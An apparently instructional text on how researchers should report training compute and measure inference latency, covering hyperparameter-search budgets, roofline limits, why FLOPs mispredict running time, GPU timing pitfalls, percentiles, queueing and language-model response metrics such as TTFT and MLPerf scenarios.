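Few reported totals include all the computation a project used. *Backward-State Policy* reports 5,856 GPU-hours for 112 training runs but leaves out test launches and discarded runs. Because the paper lists these exclusions, readers can treat the figure as a minimum for the whole project.

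Some definitions of training compute leave out failed work on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which gives an industry view, excludes discarded versions of a model. It also excludes operations repeated to save memory, since they don't make the model more capable. These exclusions make sense for comparing models' capabilities, but the resulting figure understates how much compute a group planning similar research would need.

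### How the search budget changes the ranking

The size of the search also affects which method looks best. Dodge and colleagues' curve, introduced earlier, shows the expected best validation score after n random trials. A validation score is measured on data set aside for choosing settings.

Suppose method A scores 80 in every trial, while method B scores 70 with probability 0.8 and 90 with probability 0.2. The probability that all n trials of B score 70 is 0.8ⁿ, and otherwise B's best score is 90. B's expected best score is therefore 70 × 0.8ⁿ + 90 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

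| Trials | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 77.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 79.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 87.9 |

A looks better on average when each method gets up to three trials, and B looks better with four or more. If a paper reported only B's result of 90, readers would not know that a user with time for two trials should choose A.

Trials of different methods can take very different amounts of time, so Dodge and colleagues also plot the curve against hours. They compared three ways of feeding words into a classifier of film reviews. With less than two hours, simple word vectors did best. With six hours to a day, adding ELMo, a pretrained language model, and leaving its weights unchanged worked better. With ten days, training ELMo's weights as well worked better.

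The formula that Dodge and colleagues use for the curve is exact if the probabilities are known, but in practice they come from finished trials. Suppose B's probabilities come from just five trials, one of which scored 90. A random three of those five include the 90 with probability 3/5, which gives an expected best of 82 and puts B ahead after three trials instead of four. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* recommends this calculation, which never draws the same trial twice. With N finished trials sorted from worst to best, it is

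E[best of n] = Σ vⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where vⱼ is the j-th score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the paper's simulations with 25 finished trials, the original formula ranked two text classifiers the wrong way round for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it still depends on which trials happened to be run. Another five trials of B might include two scores of 90 or none. Resampling the finished trials, a common way to estimate this uncertainty, works badly here. In another of the paper's simulations, with 50 finished trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) offers confidence bands for the whole curve that are exact when scores vary continuously and otherwise, if anything, too wide.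 An author who has run only a few trials can at least report every score.

### Awkward cases

When training uses more than one type of chip, authors can list GPU-hours for each type, as the fMRI study does with about 9,680 on A800s and 667 on A100s. To get total FLOPs, they should calculate the FLOPs for each type and add them. The European Commission suggests averaging the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, but this works only if all the chips run for the same time. If eight A100s run for 72 hours and four H100s run for 10 hours, at equal utilization, using the average overstates total FLOPs by about half. The Commission's guidelines also say to calculate separately for periods with different numbers of chips, which avoids this error.

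When several jobs share a GPU, adding up their durations counts the same hour more than once. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the durations of ten overlapping runs summed to 105 hours, but the runs all took place within 11.2 hours. The paper estimates that they used 11.2 GPU-hours, on the stated assumption that they shared one GPU throughout. It lists CPU core-hours as unknown because nobody recorded how many cores were active.

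Congestion on a cluster can also make running times meaningless. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) therefore estimates GPU-hours by calculating FLOPs as 6 × parameters × tokens and dividing by an assumed 400 TFLOP/s per GPU. With an allowance for other experiments, it estimates about 3,000 GPU-hours for the project. It gives the cost as about $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, but 3,000 hours at that price would cost $6,000. Readers can tell that one of the numbers is wrong because the paper states both the hours and the price.

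**Fine-tuning someone else's model.** Researchers who fine-tune a model can report the compute for their own training in full. They should name the exact version of the base model and cite its published training compute, if any, as a separate figure. Epoch AI's database also keeps the two figures separate. The multiplier of 3 may be too high here. If most of the weights stay fixed, the backward pass can skip computing gradients for those weights, and the multiplier falls towards 2. The ratio of the two figures can also matter legally. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's guidelines use one third of the original model's training compute as an indicative threshold for treating whoever modifies a model as its provider.

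Researchers who use a model through a paid API usually don't know what chips it runs on or how many requests share them. They can't convert the response time into GPU-hours, because it includes network delays and queueing. But they can report the model's name and version, the dates they used it, the number of requests, the input and output tokens, and the amount paid. Token counts are more useful than the bill alone because prices change. If the model's weights are public, a reader can also estimate the FLOPs at about two per active parameter per token.

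The token count should include failed requests and discarded answers. If a project generates 100 training examples through an API and keeps the best ten, someone repeating it has to pay for all 100. When the generated data isn't public, the Commission likewise counts the compute used to generate all the examples, including discarded ones.

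## Why operation and parameter counts do not give running time

An author can calculate a model's operation and parameter counts from its design, without running the model or naming a machine. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) gives this convenience as the reason papers still widely report FLOPs, years after researchers showed that FLOPs predict running time poorly.

To convert an operation count into a running time, a reader has to divide it by the chip's actual speed. The training runs described above reached 8% to 56% of their chips' peak speed, and in inference the share can be below 1%. A chip may fall short of its peak because it is waiting for data from memory or has too little work to do in parallel. The software library may also lack a fast routine for some operation, or the software may take longer to issue instructions than the chip takes to carry them out.

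### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a paper from 2008, offer a simple way to include memory. Suppose a program performs W operations and moves Q bytes between the chip and its main memory. The chip performs at most P operations per second, and the memory delivers at most B bytes per second. The calculations then take at least W/P seconds and the transfers at least Q/B. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the program can't finish before the slower one does:

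t ≥ max(W/P, Q/B)

Dividing W by the time gives the highest speed the program can reach:

W/t ≤ min(P, B · I), where I = W/Q

I is the operational intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. The limit rises with I until I = P/B, then stays flat at P. A program with I below P/B is memory-bound, so a chip with faster arithmetic wouldn't help, while a program with I above P/B is compute-bound.

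*PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second for NVIDIA's A100. Dividing the peak of 312 TFLOP/s given earlier by this bandwidth puts the bend at about 153 operations per byte.

Text generation has a far lower operational intensity than that. A language model generates one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each one. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each reads 14 gigabytes per token. At two operations per parameter, it also does 14 billion operations, so its operational intensity is 1 operation per byte. A GPU with a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second needs at least 7 milliseconds per token, and a laptop with 100 gigabytes per second needs at least 140 milliseconds. Both machines do the same number of operations, which would take only 0.045 milliseconds at the A100's peak rate.

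The table applies the same two limits to other uses of this model on the GPU. It counts only the weights, not the stored results for earlier tokens, which the GPU also has to read.

| Task | Operations | Bytes read | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 16-bit weights | 14 billion | 14 GB | 7 ms |
| One token, 4-bit weights | 14 billion | 3.5 GB | 1.75 ms |
| One token for each of 32 users at once | 448 billion | 14 GB | 7 ms |
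| Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 14 trillion | 14 GB | 45 ms |

Quantization cuts the minimum time to a quarter but leaves the operation count unchanged. Serving 32 users at once multiplies the operation count by 32, yet the minimum time stays the same because the weights are read only once for all of them. Only the long prompt is compute-bound. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split between reading a prompt and generating text.

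Which of two chips is faster can therefore depend on the task. According to *PipeWeave*, NVIDIA's H20 has about 15% of the H800's peak computing speed but 120% of its memory bandwidth. The H800 should process a long prompt several times faster, but the H20 has a lower minimum time for generating one user's text, at 3.5 milliseconds per token compared with the H800's 4.2.

The roofline gives a minimum time, and real programs can take much longer. *PipeWeave* used it to predict the time of matrix multiplications, with an average error of 11% on the H20 and 127% on the H800. Programs come close to the H20's peak because it has few enough arithmetic units to keep busy, while few programs come close to the H800's peak.

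### Equal counts, unequal times

Designers of small image networks ran into this problem early. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) built test networks with nearly equal operation counts and timed them on a desktop GPU (GTX 1080 Ti) and a phone chip (Snapdragon 810).

One test varied the shape of a layer. An image network holds its intermediate results as channels, each a grid of numbers, and the simplest convolution layer combines c₁ input channels into c₂ output channels at every position. On a grid of h × w positions, the layer needs

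operations = h · w · c₁ · c₂

memory accesses = h · w · (c₁ + c₂) + c₁ · c₂

where one operation is a multiplication plus an addition. With 128 channels in and 128 out on a 56 × 56 grid, that is 51 million operations and 0.82 million memory accesses. With 36 in and 432 out, there are slightly fewer operations, 49 million, but 1.48 million accesses. The GPU processed 1,480 batches per second with the first shape and 748 with the second. A similar change on the phone chip, which also raised memory accesses by about 80%, lowered its speed only from 76 to 58 images per second.

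Another test split a layer into four smaller ones that ran in sequence. The GPU's speed fell from 2,446 batches per second to 752, because each small layer had too little work to run in parallel. The phone chip, which ran a single thread, slowed by only about 4%.

Running time also depends on library support. Ma and colleagues cite a method that removes 75% of the operations by replacing convolutions with less demanding ones, yet made a network slower on a GPU. They found that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, was specially optimized for the 3 × 3 convolutions that the method had removed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models*, add that cuDNN can compute the same convolution in several ways, each with a different number of operations. The count in a paper may therefore differ from the number of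 operations the chip performs.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that these effects can change which model looks best. It plots the accuracy of well-known image classifiers against parameter count, FLOPs and speed on a V100 GPU. EfficientNets, which were designed by an automated search for low FLOPs, were among the most accurate models for a given number of parameters or FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were the most accurate at a given speed. Researchers could therefore present either family as the more efficient one by choosing which measure to plot.

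The same group enlarged a small Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats them like words, by either adding layers or widening the existing ones. A 48-layer version looked clearly better than a wide version with about the same number of parameters and FLOPs. The wide version was no longer necessarily worse when the group compared time per image, because a chip can compute the parts of a wide layer in parallel but must compute layers in order.

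Parameter counts can be even more misleading. Some models use the same parameters in many layers, so they have few parameters and a lot of computation. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their many parts, have the opposite profile. The count can even move in the wrong direction, as in these figures from Dehghani and colleagues for one ViT with different patch sizes, timed on Google's TPU chips:

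| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with the most parameters is 65 times faster than the one with the fewest. Larger patches mean there are fewer of them to process, but the layer that takes each patch as input needs more parameters.

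### Fixed software overhead

A GPU depends on software running on the CPU, which sends it a series of small programs called kernels. If the GPU finishes each kernel before the next one arrives, it sits idle, and the running time depends on how many kernels there are instead of how much work each one does. With n kernels and c seconds of CPU time to send each one, the minimum time becomes

t ≥ max(W/P, Q/B, n · c)

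*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured this overhead for language, speech and image models. The main tests used three common software frameworks and GPUs from several generations. In PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, BERT (a language model often used to classify text) took 13.6 milliseconds on an RTX 8000 to process one text of 128 tokens. It took 13.4 milliseconds to process four such texts, or one text of 512 tokens, or one short text with the model's layers made twice as wide, although each change multiplies the operations by roughly four or more.

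Faster chips don't help when a model processes one text at a time. In that setting, BERT ran more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed was 2.75 times as high. Running time depends on the whole computer, including its CPU, so a hardware description that names only the GPU is incomplete.

A design that needs fewer operations can still run slower if it adds kernels. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the network, so it uses 42% fewer multiply-add operations than BERT and trains 33% faster. But it was slower than BERT in the group's inference tests, even with larger batches, because the shortening steps add kernels.

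Better software can remove much of the overhead. TorchScript and ONNX Runtime, which compile the network before running it, gave average speedups of 34% and 71% over ordinary PyTorch when processing one input at a time with 16-bit numbers. With batches of more than 16, the frameworks differed little because the GPU had enough work to hide the overhead. These results come from PyTorch 1.12 and may not hold for current versions. The overhead mainly affects people who process one input at a time, such as the engineer with a camera, and data centers that group many requests can largely ignore it.

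### A correction that could not be reproduced

If operation counts are wrong in a regular way, a formula might correct them. Asperti and colleagues proposed one for convolution layers, called α-FLOPs:

T = α · FLOPs, with α = ((S_K + β · (S − S_K)) / S)^γ

S is the number of positions in the layer's input, and K is the width of the patch that the layer processes at each position. S_K grows slowly with K, and β and γ come from fitting the formula to timings on a particular GPU. α is 1 when S equals S_K, and it falls as S grows because a GPU can process many positions at once.

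Asperti and colleagues used a Quadro T2000, a laptop GPU from 2019. Barba Roque and Cruz repeated their experiments on an RTX 4090, which has 16 times as many cores, and averaged 2,000 runs of each layer.

Layers with equal FLOPs can take very different times. In one experiment that enlarged the patch and shrank the image to keep the operation count constant, the time rose roughly with the square of the patch width. But for layers with 150 channels, the time suddenly dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the patch was more than 19 pixels wide. Above that width, these layers were faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many operations. The most likely cause is that NVIDIA's library switched to another routine.

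The original study timed only a sample of layer sizes. Barba Roque and Cruz timed every size in the same range and found jumps in running time that did not show up in the sample. In one experiment, layers ran 17–20% faster when their number of output channels was a multiple of four, so adding a channel could make a layer faster.

In one experiment, the correction formula's estimates were within about 5% of the measured times. In most of the others, they were far too low. Its typical error was about 47% of the range of measured times in the patch-width experiment, and between 48% and 82% in another. One weakness is that α doesn't depend on the number of channels, which had a large effect on the RTX 4090.

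The failure may also be due to differences in method. The original paper doesn't report its deep-learning library, its software versions or the timings used to fit the formula. Its published code multiplies the result by 0.0375 without explanation and leaves out a factor of 2 that appears in the paper. Without a full compute statement, Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess the missing details, so they can't tell how much of the failure comes from the newer GPU.

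### Predicting latency on a device nobody has tested

More elaborate methods can predict latency well when their developers have timings from the target device. *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025) reports average errors of at most 4.8% on phone CPUs and 8.6% on phone GPUs. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) analyzes each layer separately and predicts the latency of five microcontroller applications with an average error of 3.57%.

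Latency is harder to predict for an unfamiliar type of network, and operation counts predict it poorly. *NN-Former* (2025) fits prediction methods to nine families of networks and tests them on a tenth, AlexNet-type image networks. The average error was 45% with FLOPs alone, 11% with the paper's own predictor, which takes the network's structure into account, and 7% with nn-Meter, an older predictor.

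*Understanding the Performance of Deep Computer Vision Models* (Dhanani, Kayani and colleagues, 2026) timed several hundred networks on a CPU, a GPU and an NPU (a chip built for neural networks). It scored each method of predicting running time by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A straight-line fit to FLOPs scored below 0.07 on every device, and the roofline scored below zero. Formulas fitted separately to each device scored 0.42 to 0.49, but a single formula for all three scored −0.02, even though the device was one of its inputs.

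A reader whose hardware differs from the author's needs predictions for a device that nobody has timed. The table gives the average errors of such predictions in three recent studies. The tasks differ between studies, so the errors are comparable only within a study.

| Study | What it predicts | Its own method | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geimer and colleagues | Training steps on 21 consumer GPUs | 14% | 52% (scaling by peak speed) |
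| *PipeWeave* | Main steps of language models on 5 GPUs absent from its training data | 13% | 80% (roofline) |
| *TileSight* | Matrix multiplications on 4 NVIDIA GPUs | 12% | 34% (roofline) |

Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis (2026), in *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs*, run the actual workload on a powerful host GPU instead of using a formula. They restrict the host's cores and clock speed to match the weaker target GPU. The method needs no timings from the target, but it doesn't imitate the target's memory bandwidth. Predictions made on two different host GPUs differed by 13% on average.

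*PipeWeave* calculates how much work each part of the chip must do and trains a small neural network to estimate how efficiently the chip will do it. For whole language models, its average error was 10.7% on GPUs outside its training data. *TileSight* (2026) calculates times from how a GPU divides a matrix into tiles. It reports that NeuSight, a learned predictor, was slightly better on the A100, which was in NeuSight's training data, but lost that advantage on newer GPUs.

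Running-time predictions can fail even for a familiar chip. Wang and colleagues tested Habitat, which measures a program on one GPU and scales the time to another. On an H100, its average error was 1.1% with all 114 processor groups active, but 42% when programs could use only 16. Some delays last a fixed number of clock cycles, while others depend on how many requests are queueing for the same part of the chip, so one scaling factor can't be right for both.

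For GPUs from a single manufacturer, predictions of running time on new hardware from measurements on old hardware have an average error of 10–14%, which is good enough for many decisions. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* calls such prediction an unsolved problem, which now seems too pessimistic for these GPUs. But nearly all of the evidence comes from NVIDIA GPUs. *TileSight*'s error was 23% on AMD's MI210, and none of the three studies tested phones or microcontrollers.

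Individual predictions can also be much further off than the average. In Geimer and colleagues' tests, one prediction in twenty was off by more than 34%. If inference predictions were equally uncertain, an engineer with a 33-millisecond deadline could be fairly confident in a prediction of 20 milliseconds, but would have reason to borrow the device and time the model on it if the prediction were 30.

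### When counts are enough

Operation counts, unlike timings, don't go out of date. Barba Roque and Cruz's layers ran about ten times faster than in the original study, but their operation counts were the same. Counts are therefore suitable for comparing research over many years and for adding up training compute, as in the previous section. Training usually processes large batches, which hide much of the software overhead, and reporting utilization accounts for the rest.

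Counts can also be enough for comparing versions of one model on one machine. In the ViT table, the chips performed between 8 and 14 billion operations per millisecond at every patch size, while the total number of operations varied 84-fold, so a reader who knew one running time could have estimated the others to within a factor of about 1.6. Dehghani and colleagues agree that a single measure may be enough within a model family, but their own test of deep and wide ViTs is an exception.

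An operation count can rule a device out, as it did for the 168-megahertz microcontroller in the prosthetic-hand example, but a low count doesn't show that a device is fast enough. Even a high count doesn't rule a device out if the library can do the same calculation with fewer operations.

For a language model serving one user, the parameter count is more useful than the operation count. Multiplying the parameter count by the bytes per parameter and dividing by the memory bandwidth gives the minimum time per token on any device that can hold the model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for that token.

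Designers choosing among thousands of candidates can't time them all. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) uses the roofline to estimate the latency of more than 50,000 language-model designs in about 20 minutes, then times the most promising ones on real hardware. The estimates only need to rank the designs roughly correctly, because the final choice is based on measured times.

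## Measuring inference latency and throughput

A latency figure depends on when the clock starts and stops, and on what else the machine is doing in the meantime. Common mistakes can make the figure wrong by a factor of ten, so authors should report how they measured it along with the result.

### Timing one model on one device

The first step is to fix the input size and the batch size, and to report both. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its pixels and the operations in a convolution layer, so a detector timed on 320 × 320 images could be four times slower on 640 × 640 images. Most image classifiers do the same operations for every image, so random inputs of the right size are enough for timing the network. Real inputs are necessary when the amount of work depends on the content, as in the Thales system, which runs its network once for each warm spot.

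The next step is to warm up by running the model several times without recording the latency. During the first pass, the software loads its routines and reserves memory, and it may also compile the network or try several ways of computing a convolution. Suppose the first pass takes 2 seconds and the next 99 take 10 milliseconds each. Without a warm-up, the average is 29.9 milliseconds, about three times the normal latency. A new input size can trigger the same work again, so the warm-up should cover every size in the test. Some applications restart the program for each input, so their users experience the slow first pass every time. For these applications, a paper should report the latency of the first pass separately.

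The worst mistake is to stop the clock before the GPU has finished. A call to the model returns once the CPU has queued the kernels for the GPU, which can be long before the GPU has run them. If queueing takes 2 milliseconds and the GPU needs 20, a clock that stops when the call returns shows 2 milliseconds. At one frame per call, the paper would then report 500 frames per second instead of 50.

The remedy is a command that makes the CPU wait until the GPU is idle. In PyTorch, the whole measurement looks like this:

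```
for _ in range(50):                  # warm-up
    model(x)
torch.cuda.synchronize()             # wait for the warm-up to finish

times = []
for _ in range(1000):
    start = time.perf_counter()
    model(x)
    torch.cuda.synchronize()         # wait for the GPU
    times.append(time.perf_counter() - start)
```

Leaving out the earlier of the two waiting commands has the opposite effect, because the first recorded time then includes leftover warm-up work.

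A reader can sometimes catch this mistake from the published numbers. The roofline calculation above gave a minimum of 7 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so a reported time of 1 millisecond would be wrong. Authors can check their own code by raising the batch size, which eventually makes the GPU's work take longer but hardly changes the CPU's queueing time. The batch has to be large, since Fernandez and colleagues found that BERT took as long for four texts as for one even when timed correctly.

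The same mistake can also shift time from one part of a program to another. A program that copies the model's output back to the CPU has to wait for the GPU to finish. Timing each part without the command that waits for the GPU therefore makes the network look very fast and the code that handles its output look slow, although the total is right. Developers might then optimize the wrong part.

### Medians, percentiles and the number of runs

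Running times vary even for the same input. They have a minimum, but can go far above it when the operating system or another program interrupts. Hoefler and Belli (2015), in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, give twelve rules for reporting performance. One is not to assume, without checking, that measurements are normally distributed. Another is to consider whether an average or a median is useful at all, because some applications depend on the slow cases.

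The median is the middle value of the sorted times, and the 95th and 99th percentiles are the times that 95% and 99% of the runs don't exceed. Suppose a detector takes 20 milliseconds in 95 runs out of 100 and 60 milliseconds in the other five. Its mean is 22 milliseconds and its median is 20, both below the 33 milliseconds between camera frames. But one frame in twenty, or about 1.5 per second, is late. The 95th percentile is also 20 milliseconds, so only the 99th, at 60, reflects the late frames. If authors know the deadline, they can instead report the share of runs that missed it.

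Estimating a high percentile of latency takes many runs. The chance that n independent runs all fall below the true 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 runs, so even the slowest of 100 runs is often too low an estimate. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 runs, or 59 for the 95th percentile. With that many runs, one can be fairly sure of seeing at least one slow case, but a precise estimate takes many more. At 20 milliseconds each, a thousand runs take only 20 seconds.

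Hoefler and Belli also want authors to give a confidence interval when measurements vary. For the median they use one that works for any distribution. With n sorted times, the 95% interval runs from the time at the lower rank to the time at the upper rank:

lower rank = ⌊(n − 1.96√n) / 2⌋

upper rank = ⌈1 + (n + 1.96√n) / 2⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. With 100 runs, the interval goes from the 40th-shortest time to the 61st-shortest. The formula assumes the runs are independent, but consecutive runs of one program often aren't, because they share a memory layout and the chip may be warming up. Restarting the program several times gives a better idea of the variation.

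Hoefler and Belli recommend the ordinary mean for averaging times and the harmonic mean for averaging rates, such as images per second. Suppose one run processes 100 images in 10 seconds and another processes 100 in 2.5 seconds. The speeds are 10 and 40 images per second, and their ordinary mean is 25. But the machine processed 200 images in 12.5 seconds, which is 16 per second. The harmonic mean also gives 16, but dividing total images by total time leaves less room for error.

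### Model time and end-to-end time

The code above times only the network, but a user also waits for the steps before and after it. The table shows how the time might divide up for a detector that reads compressed images.

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Load and decompress the image | 6 |
| Resize it and rescale the pixel values | 3 |
| Copy it to the GPU | 1 |
| Run the network | 8 |
| Remove duplicate detections and format the result | 4 |
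| Total | 22 |

At 8 milliseconds per frame, the network alone could process 125 frames per second, but a program that does these steps in order manages only 45. If the program works on several frames at once, decompressing one while the GPU processes another, its throughput could approach 125, though each frame would still take at least 22 milliseconds. Halving the network's time to 4 milliseconds would reduce the 22-millisecond total by only 18%.

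If the model runs on a remote server, latency also depends on where it is measured. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, compares two points for measuring how soon a language model starts to answer. The time measured at the user's end includes delays from the network, gateway and firewall, as well as queueing and prompt processing, while the time measured at the inference engine includes only the last two. Either measurement is valid, but a paper has to specify which one it used.

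Authors who report the latency of each stage should also measure the total latency directly. The stages' average latencies add up to the average total, but percentiles don't add up this way. If the slow cases of different stages rarely coincide, the sum of the stages' 99th percentiles is higher than the 99th percentile of the total.

### Batch size, throughput and waiting

NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists throughput and latency for Swin Base, an image classifier, on four GPUs. The fourth column below is one second divided by the throughput.

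| GPU | Batch size | Images per second | 1 / throughput (ms) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 64 | 4,886 | 0.20 | 13.10 |
| H100 | 128 | 2,971 | 0.34 | 43.19 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 2,713 | 0.37 | 11.79 |
| L40S | 32 | 1,392 | 0.72 | 23.29 |

The B200 takes 13.1 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images, an average of 0.2 milliseconds per image. Reporting 0.2 milliseconds as the latency would understate it by a factor of 64, because all the images finish together. The different batch sizes also make the latencies in the table hard to compare. The H100 has more than twice the throughput of the L40S and nearly twice the latency, because its batch is four times as large. The H100 would probably be faster on a single image.

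These latencies exclude the time it takes to collect a batch. A single camera at 30 frames per second takes 2.1 seconds to supply 64 frames, so the first frame would wait 2.1 seconds before 13 milliseconds of computation. A website that receives 4,000 images per second fills the batch in about 16 milliseconds and gets the first result after 29 milliseconds. Large batches therefore suit services with many users, or archived images that don't need immediate results. A server can also limit the wait. In a test that NVIDIA describes with the image classifier ResNet-50, 99% of requests had to finish within 15 milliseconds. The server collects as many images as it can without exceeding that limit, then processes them together.

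Even at a batch size of one, the reciprocal of throughput can underestimate latency. For the small detector YOLOv11s on an H100, NVIDIA lists a throughput of 948 images per second, or one every 1.05 milliseconds, but a latency of 1.26 milliseconds. The GPU was probably copying the next image while it processed the current one.

Latency also rises with load. Suppose a machine handles one request at a time, each takes S milliseconds, and requests arrive at random. If the machine is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before processing starts is

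W = ρ · S / (2 · (1 − ρ))

If processing a request takes S = 10 milliseconds, waiting adds an average of 5 milliseconds when the machine is busy half the time, 45 when it is busy 90% of the time, and 495 when it is busy 99% of the time. A reported maximum throughput of 100 requests per second is correct but of little use to someone who needs an answer within 50 milliseconds, because the average response already takes 55 milliseconds at 90 requests per second.

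A test that sends each request only after the previous reply arrives never creates a queue. If a server that normally receives 100 requests per second freezes for one second, the test records one slow request, whereas in real use about 100 requests would have been delayed.

### Response times of language models

A language model produces its answer token by token, and users can start reading before it has finished, so its latency needs more than one number. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) defines time to first token (TTFT) as the time between starting a request and receiving the first output token. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time for each token after that. For an answer of n tokens, the total response time is

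total = TTFT + (n − 1) · TPOT

Conventions for TPOT differ slightly. KubeDojo's *Benchmarking LLM Inference*, a set of course notes, divides the time after the first token by the number of output tokens, n, instead of n − 1. This makes no practical difference for a 300-token answer but halves the result for a two-token answer. The notes also distinguish TPOT from inter-token latency, the gap between one token and the next. A one-second pause during a 300-token answer raises TPOT by only about 3 milliseconds but is easy to see as the longest gap. The 99th percentile of that answer's gaps would not show the pause, because one gap in 299 is less than 1%.

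For example, the GPU needs at least 90 milliseconds to read a 2,000-token prompt with the 7-billion-parameter model from the roofline section, or 180 milliseconds at half its peak speed. Adding 40 milliseconds for the network and 50 in the queue to the 180 gives a TTFT of 270 milliseconds. With a TPOT of 10 milliseconds, a little above the 7-millisecond minimum, a 300-token answer takes 0.27 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.26 seconds. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

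| Condition | TTFT (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.27 | 3.26 |
| Prompt of 20,000 tokens | 1.89 | 4.88 |
| Answer of 600 tokens | 0.27 | 6.26 |
| Busy server (queue of 500 ms, TPOT of 20 ms) | 0.72 | 6.70 |
| 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 0.27 | 33.26 |

A longer prompt mainly delays the first token. The 4.88-second estimate is somewhat low, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the prompt's length, and the GPU reads more stored results for every new token. A longer answer adds time in proportion to its length.

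The reasoning that many current models write before they answer has by far the largest effect. Here it makes the response ten times as long. TTFT stays at 0.27 seconds if the first reasoning token counts as output, but if the application hides the reasoning, the user sees nothing for 30 seconds. Authors should state which token they used to measure TTFT and how many reasoning tokens the model wrote. The number of reasoning tokens varies between questions, so it is useful to report the median and a high percentile of output length alongside the times.

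Simultaneous users slow each other down because each prompt takes computation, reading each user's stored results uses memory bandwidth, and new requests may have to wait for a place in the batch. The slowdown is smaller than one might expect because the GPU reads the weights once for all users.

IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026) lists the state of the cache as another condition that affects latency. Many servers save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The advice to repeat every measurement is therefore risky for language models. Someone who sends the same prompt a thousand times may measure the full processing time once and the cached time 999 times. The median latency would then be correct for a chatbot whose requests all start with the same long instructions, but far too low for a service that summarizes a new document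 each time.

### MLPerf Inference

With so many conditions to choose, companies could each pick those that flatter their own chips. MLPerf Inference is a benchmark that sets the conditions for everyone. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it, and companies submit results for their own systems. A program called the load generator sends requests in a fixed pattern, or scenario. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* listed these four scenarios in October 2025:

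| Scenario | When requests arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the previous reply | 90th-percentile latency |
| Multiple stream | Eight samples at a time, each group after the previous reply | 99th-percentile latency |
| Server | At random times | Highest request rate at which 99% of requests meet a latency limit |
| Offline | All at the start | Throughput |

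The single-stream scenario resembles a phone app with one user, and the offline scenario resembles a company processing an archive. The server scenario includes the queueing described above. It generally requires at least 270,336 requests, far more than the 299 needed to see one slow case. Estimating the share of late requests to within 0.05 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 263,000 requests, which MLPerf rounds up to the next multiple of 8,192.

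Every model also has an accuracy target, usually 99% or 99.9% of the original model's accuracy at higher precision. Without one, a company could gain speed by quantizing the model until its answers got worse. For the language model Llama 2 70B, the answers must also be more than 90% as long as the original's, so a company can't gain speed by cutting them short. Everyone in the Closed division must run the same model, while the Open division allows other models and retraining. MLCommons requires each result to list the software, the type and number of processors, and a link to the code, which is more than most papers provide.

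The latest round, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. One of its models, Qwen3-VL, classifies products from a Shopify catalogue using images and text, and must reach an F1 score of at least 0.7824. The table shows the results NVIDIA lists for two systems, in requests per second. The interactive test is a server test with a tighter latency limit.

| System | Offline (no limit) | Server (12 s) | Interactive (1.5 s) |
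|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GB300 GPUs | 1,305 | 1,210 | 349 |
| 8 B300 GPUs | 132 | 116 | 12.9 |

A 12-second latency limit reduces the larger system's offline throughput by only 7%, but a 1.5-second limit reduces it by 73%, and reduces the smaller system's by 90%. Each GPU in the larger system handles 16% more requests than each GPU in the smaller one under the 12-second limit, and three times as many under the 1.5-second limit. The gap may widen because the larger system can spread each request over more chips, though different companies may also have tuned their software to different degrees.

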